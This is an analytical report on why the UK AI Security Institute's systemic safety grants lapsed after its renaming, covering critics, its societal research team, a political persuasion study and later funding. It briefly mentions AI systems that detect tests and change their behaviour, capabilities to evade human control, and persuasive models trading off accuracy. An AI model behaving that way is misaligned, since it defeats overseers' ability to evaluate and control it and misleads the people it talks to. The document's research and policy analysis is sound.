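Michael Birtwistle is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research institute in London. He argued that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", although the government had promised to tackle them through AISI. He also cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

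Kyle replied that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias. This reply covers bias, at least formally, but not the wider range of harms.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government ignored the question of what data AI models learn from, the biggest internet platforms would decide it. Kyle defended the new focus in general terms, saying it would protect citizens from people who would use AI against democratic values, but this does not address Dudfield's concern about training data.

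The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, welcomed the prospect of AISI examining the use of AI in defence, but feared that superficial checks would give unsafe systems official approval, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. AISI says on its *About* page that such partnerships give it privileged access to how companies develop their models. That access would be hard to replace, since AISI cannot compel companies to share models. This dispute is about how well AISI does security work and has no bearing on whether it dropped other work.

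Some later scholarship is also about model testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AISI with five other ways of governing AI, including US rules for medical devices. Rost is mainly concerned that people may be unable to oversee systems that can detect a test and change their behaviour.

Of the critics, Meyer (2025) addressed the grants most directly, in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Meyer pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services, which cast doubt on Hogarth's account. But Meyer did not ask what would happen to the grant programme, and Birtwistle, Dudfield and Khlaaf did not mention it in their statements. These criticisms are therefore evidence about the renaming, and only indirectly about the grants.

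Meyer also wrote that AISI was no longer watching societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI getting out of control. Both points turned out to be wrong, though they were a reasonable reading of the press release. In a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI's research priorities included tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control. Narayan presented the Alignment Project as part of the response.

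Alignment research became the subject of AISI's largest grant programme, although it falls outside crime and national security in the narrow sense. A model can misbehave without a criminal or a hostile state behind it. The shift in priorities therefore cannot have been a simple replacement of safety with security.

A more careful version of the narrowing argument, that AISI moved away from everyday harms but not from safety, is still plausible. In *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, AISI said it considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI made it particularly worse. A model that escapes human control meets both criteria, while a chatbot's poor advice about a career change probably meets neither. Such a move would explain why alignment work grew while the systemic grants lapsed.

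### Societal research inside AISI

AISI included some everyday harms in the same agenda, which counts against that argument. It listed "Societal Resilience" as one of six risk areas and called it a new research activity for 2025. AISI planned to track how people and organisations use AI, warn policymakers about large-scale risks, and develop remedies with outside experts. It published the agenda about five weeks after announcing the 20 awards, and many of the risks in it, such as overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market, would have suited the 2024 call.

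By the summer AISI had a Societal Resilience team, introduced in *Navigating the uncharted* (2025). The team chose fraud and crime as one of its four priorities. The other three, which don't necessarily involve a criminal, were overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI companions, and instability in the financial system.

Together, the agenda and the team's post show what became of the main topics from the systemic call:

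| Topic in the 2024 call | Place in AISI's own research by summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Excessive reliance on AI | Priority |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Priority, under a separate cyber programme |
| Misinformation | Partly covered by research on how AI influences people |
| Jobs | Of interest for monitoring |
| Schools and courts | Of interest for monitoring |
| Insurance against AI risks | Not listed |
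| Bias in emergency services and transport | Outside AISI's focus |

AISI also wrote that it was funding work on the team's four priorities through the Challenge Fund. This is the best evidence that the systemic questions moved elsewhere, because AISI connected its in-house research with outside grants. However, it did not name any funded projects. AISI's *Blog* lists the post between items dated 17 July and 7 August 2025, and the fund closed on 1 August, so researchers who learned of the priorities from the post had at most about two weeks to apply.

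The systemic grants paid outside groups to pursue their own ideas, whereas AISI's in-house team mainly gathers evidence for the government, whose priorities help to shape its research. The team may know more about the most advanced models than most grant holders, but it is less likely to produce something a hospital can use, and it may find it harder to criticise the government's own use of AI.

AISI has published a fair amount of societal research since the renaming. In September 2025 it reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In spring 2026 it analysed 177,000 tools used by AI agents to see what tasks the agents were doing, and in June it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. But none of the 18 later posts on its list, which runs to 26 October 2026, is mainly about AI's effects on society. Most are about cyberattacks, biology, misbehaving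 models or AISI's testing methods. The list is incomplete, and a few months may not mean much, but this is a sign that AISI was focusing more on security.

### The persuasion study

AISI's best-known societal research is a study of political persuasion, which it ran with four universities and published in *Science* in December 2025. The numbers here come from the July 2025 preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

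In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which researchers had told to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation, on a percentage scale. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

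The main results were:

- **Size of the effect:** Models with a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 percentage points. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.
- **Duration:** A month after conversations with the model GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.
- **Size of the model:** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
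- **Personal information:** Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.
- **Accuracy:** The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most. Using it raised the score of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

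The study shows that AISI did not drop politically sensitive subjects when it changed its name. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so AISI was still collecting data on political opinion at least six weeks after the renaming.

But this research covers only a small part of what the systemic grants covered. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a model can do to one person in a conversation, which is close to AISI's usual model testing. A systemic project would ask how newspapers, election officials or schools could limit the damage. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long conversations outside an experiment, a question about society that the study was not designed to answer.

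The result for small models strengthens the case for systemic research. If a campaign can make a freely available model as persuasive as a leading commercial one, safeguards at the biggest AI companies won't be enough, and more depends on how well the public and its institutions can cope.

### The October 2026 money

In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, about 14 times what it had once promised for the systemic grants. It said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the money would support testing, research and technical standards. "Research" could include grants to outsiders, but the description of the AISI money does not mention any. The same list does mention a £25 million challenge fund for companies and researchers working on AI and cyber security, so the Treasury was willing to advertise outside funding.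 This is moderate evidence that the £120 million did not come with a new round of systemic grants.

The Treasury listed £10 million a year for research on jobs separately from the AISI money. That is more each year than the whole systemic programme was meant to cost. The research may be connected to the AI economics institute that Rachel Reeves announced when she was chancellor. The institute would monitor AI's effects on productivity and employment, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. So at least one large systemic subject is now funded mostly outside AISI.

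The government is also spending heavily on defences against AI-assisted attacks. Its plans include £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports another £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools, for a total of £154 million. Some of this spending overlaps with systemic safety, but it mostly pays for protection rather than research, and it does not help with harms that involve no attacker.

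None of this does much to explain why a second round did not open a year earlier. The October package followed security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Hürriyet Daily News described as adding to the pressure on governments. After those incidents, ministers might have put most of the new money into security even if AISI had not been renamed.

### More ordinary causes

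The change of government in July 2024 does not explain the shift well, because Labour kept the programme. Kyle had left the department by December 2025, and a successor may have cared less about the grants, but there is no direct evidence of that. DSIT was not broken up until July 2026, after AISI had listed the programme as a past one.

Meyer suggested that the renaming was part of an effort to align with the Trump administration. The timing fits, since the UK had joined the US that week in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The government, however, said it refused because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. American pressure might explain why the government made a point of excluding bias and freedom of speech. It explains the end of the grants less well, because bias was only a small part of the call.

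Money may have contributed to the shift. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* traces AISI's £240 million to the 2025 review of departments' budgets. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029–30, that would be £60 million a year, slightly below the £66 million AISI gives as its annual funding. The comparison is rough, because the £240 million may not cover exactly those years, but it suggests a fairly flat budget rather than a deep cut. AISI could have afforded a second phase of the grants, but might have had to cut something else to fund it.

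The grants may also have been a pilot that ended. Before the call opened, ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* described it as a first round of exploratory grants. Ending a programme after disappointing results would be sensible. But AISI listed the programme as past while the projects were still underway, so it seems to have moved on before it had the full results, though interim reports could have discouraged it from continuing.

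AISI may also have lacked the staff to run another competition. Under the original timetable, a second systemic call would most likely have come in late 2025 or early 2026, when AISI was busy assessing applications to the Alignment Project. There is no direct evidence that this was the reason. If it was, AISI put alignment first but may still have cared about systemic safety.
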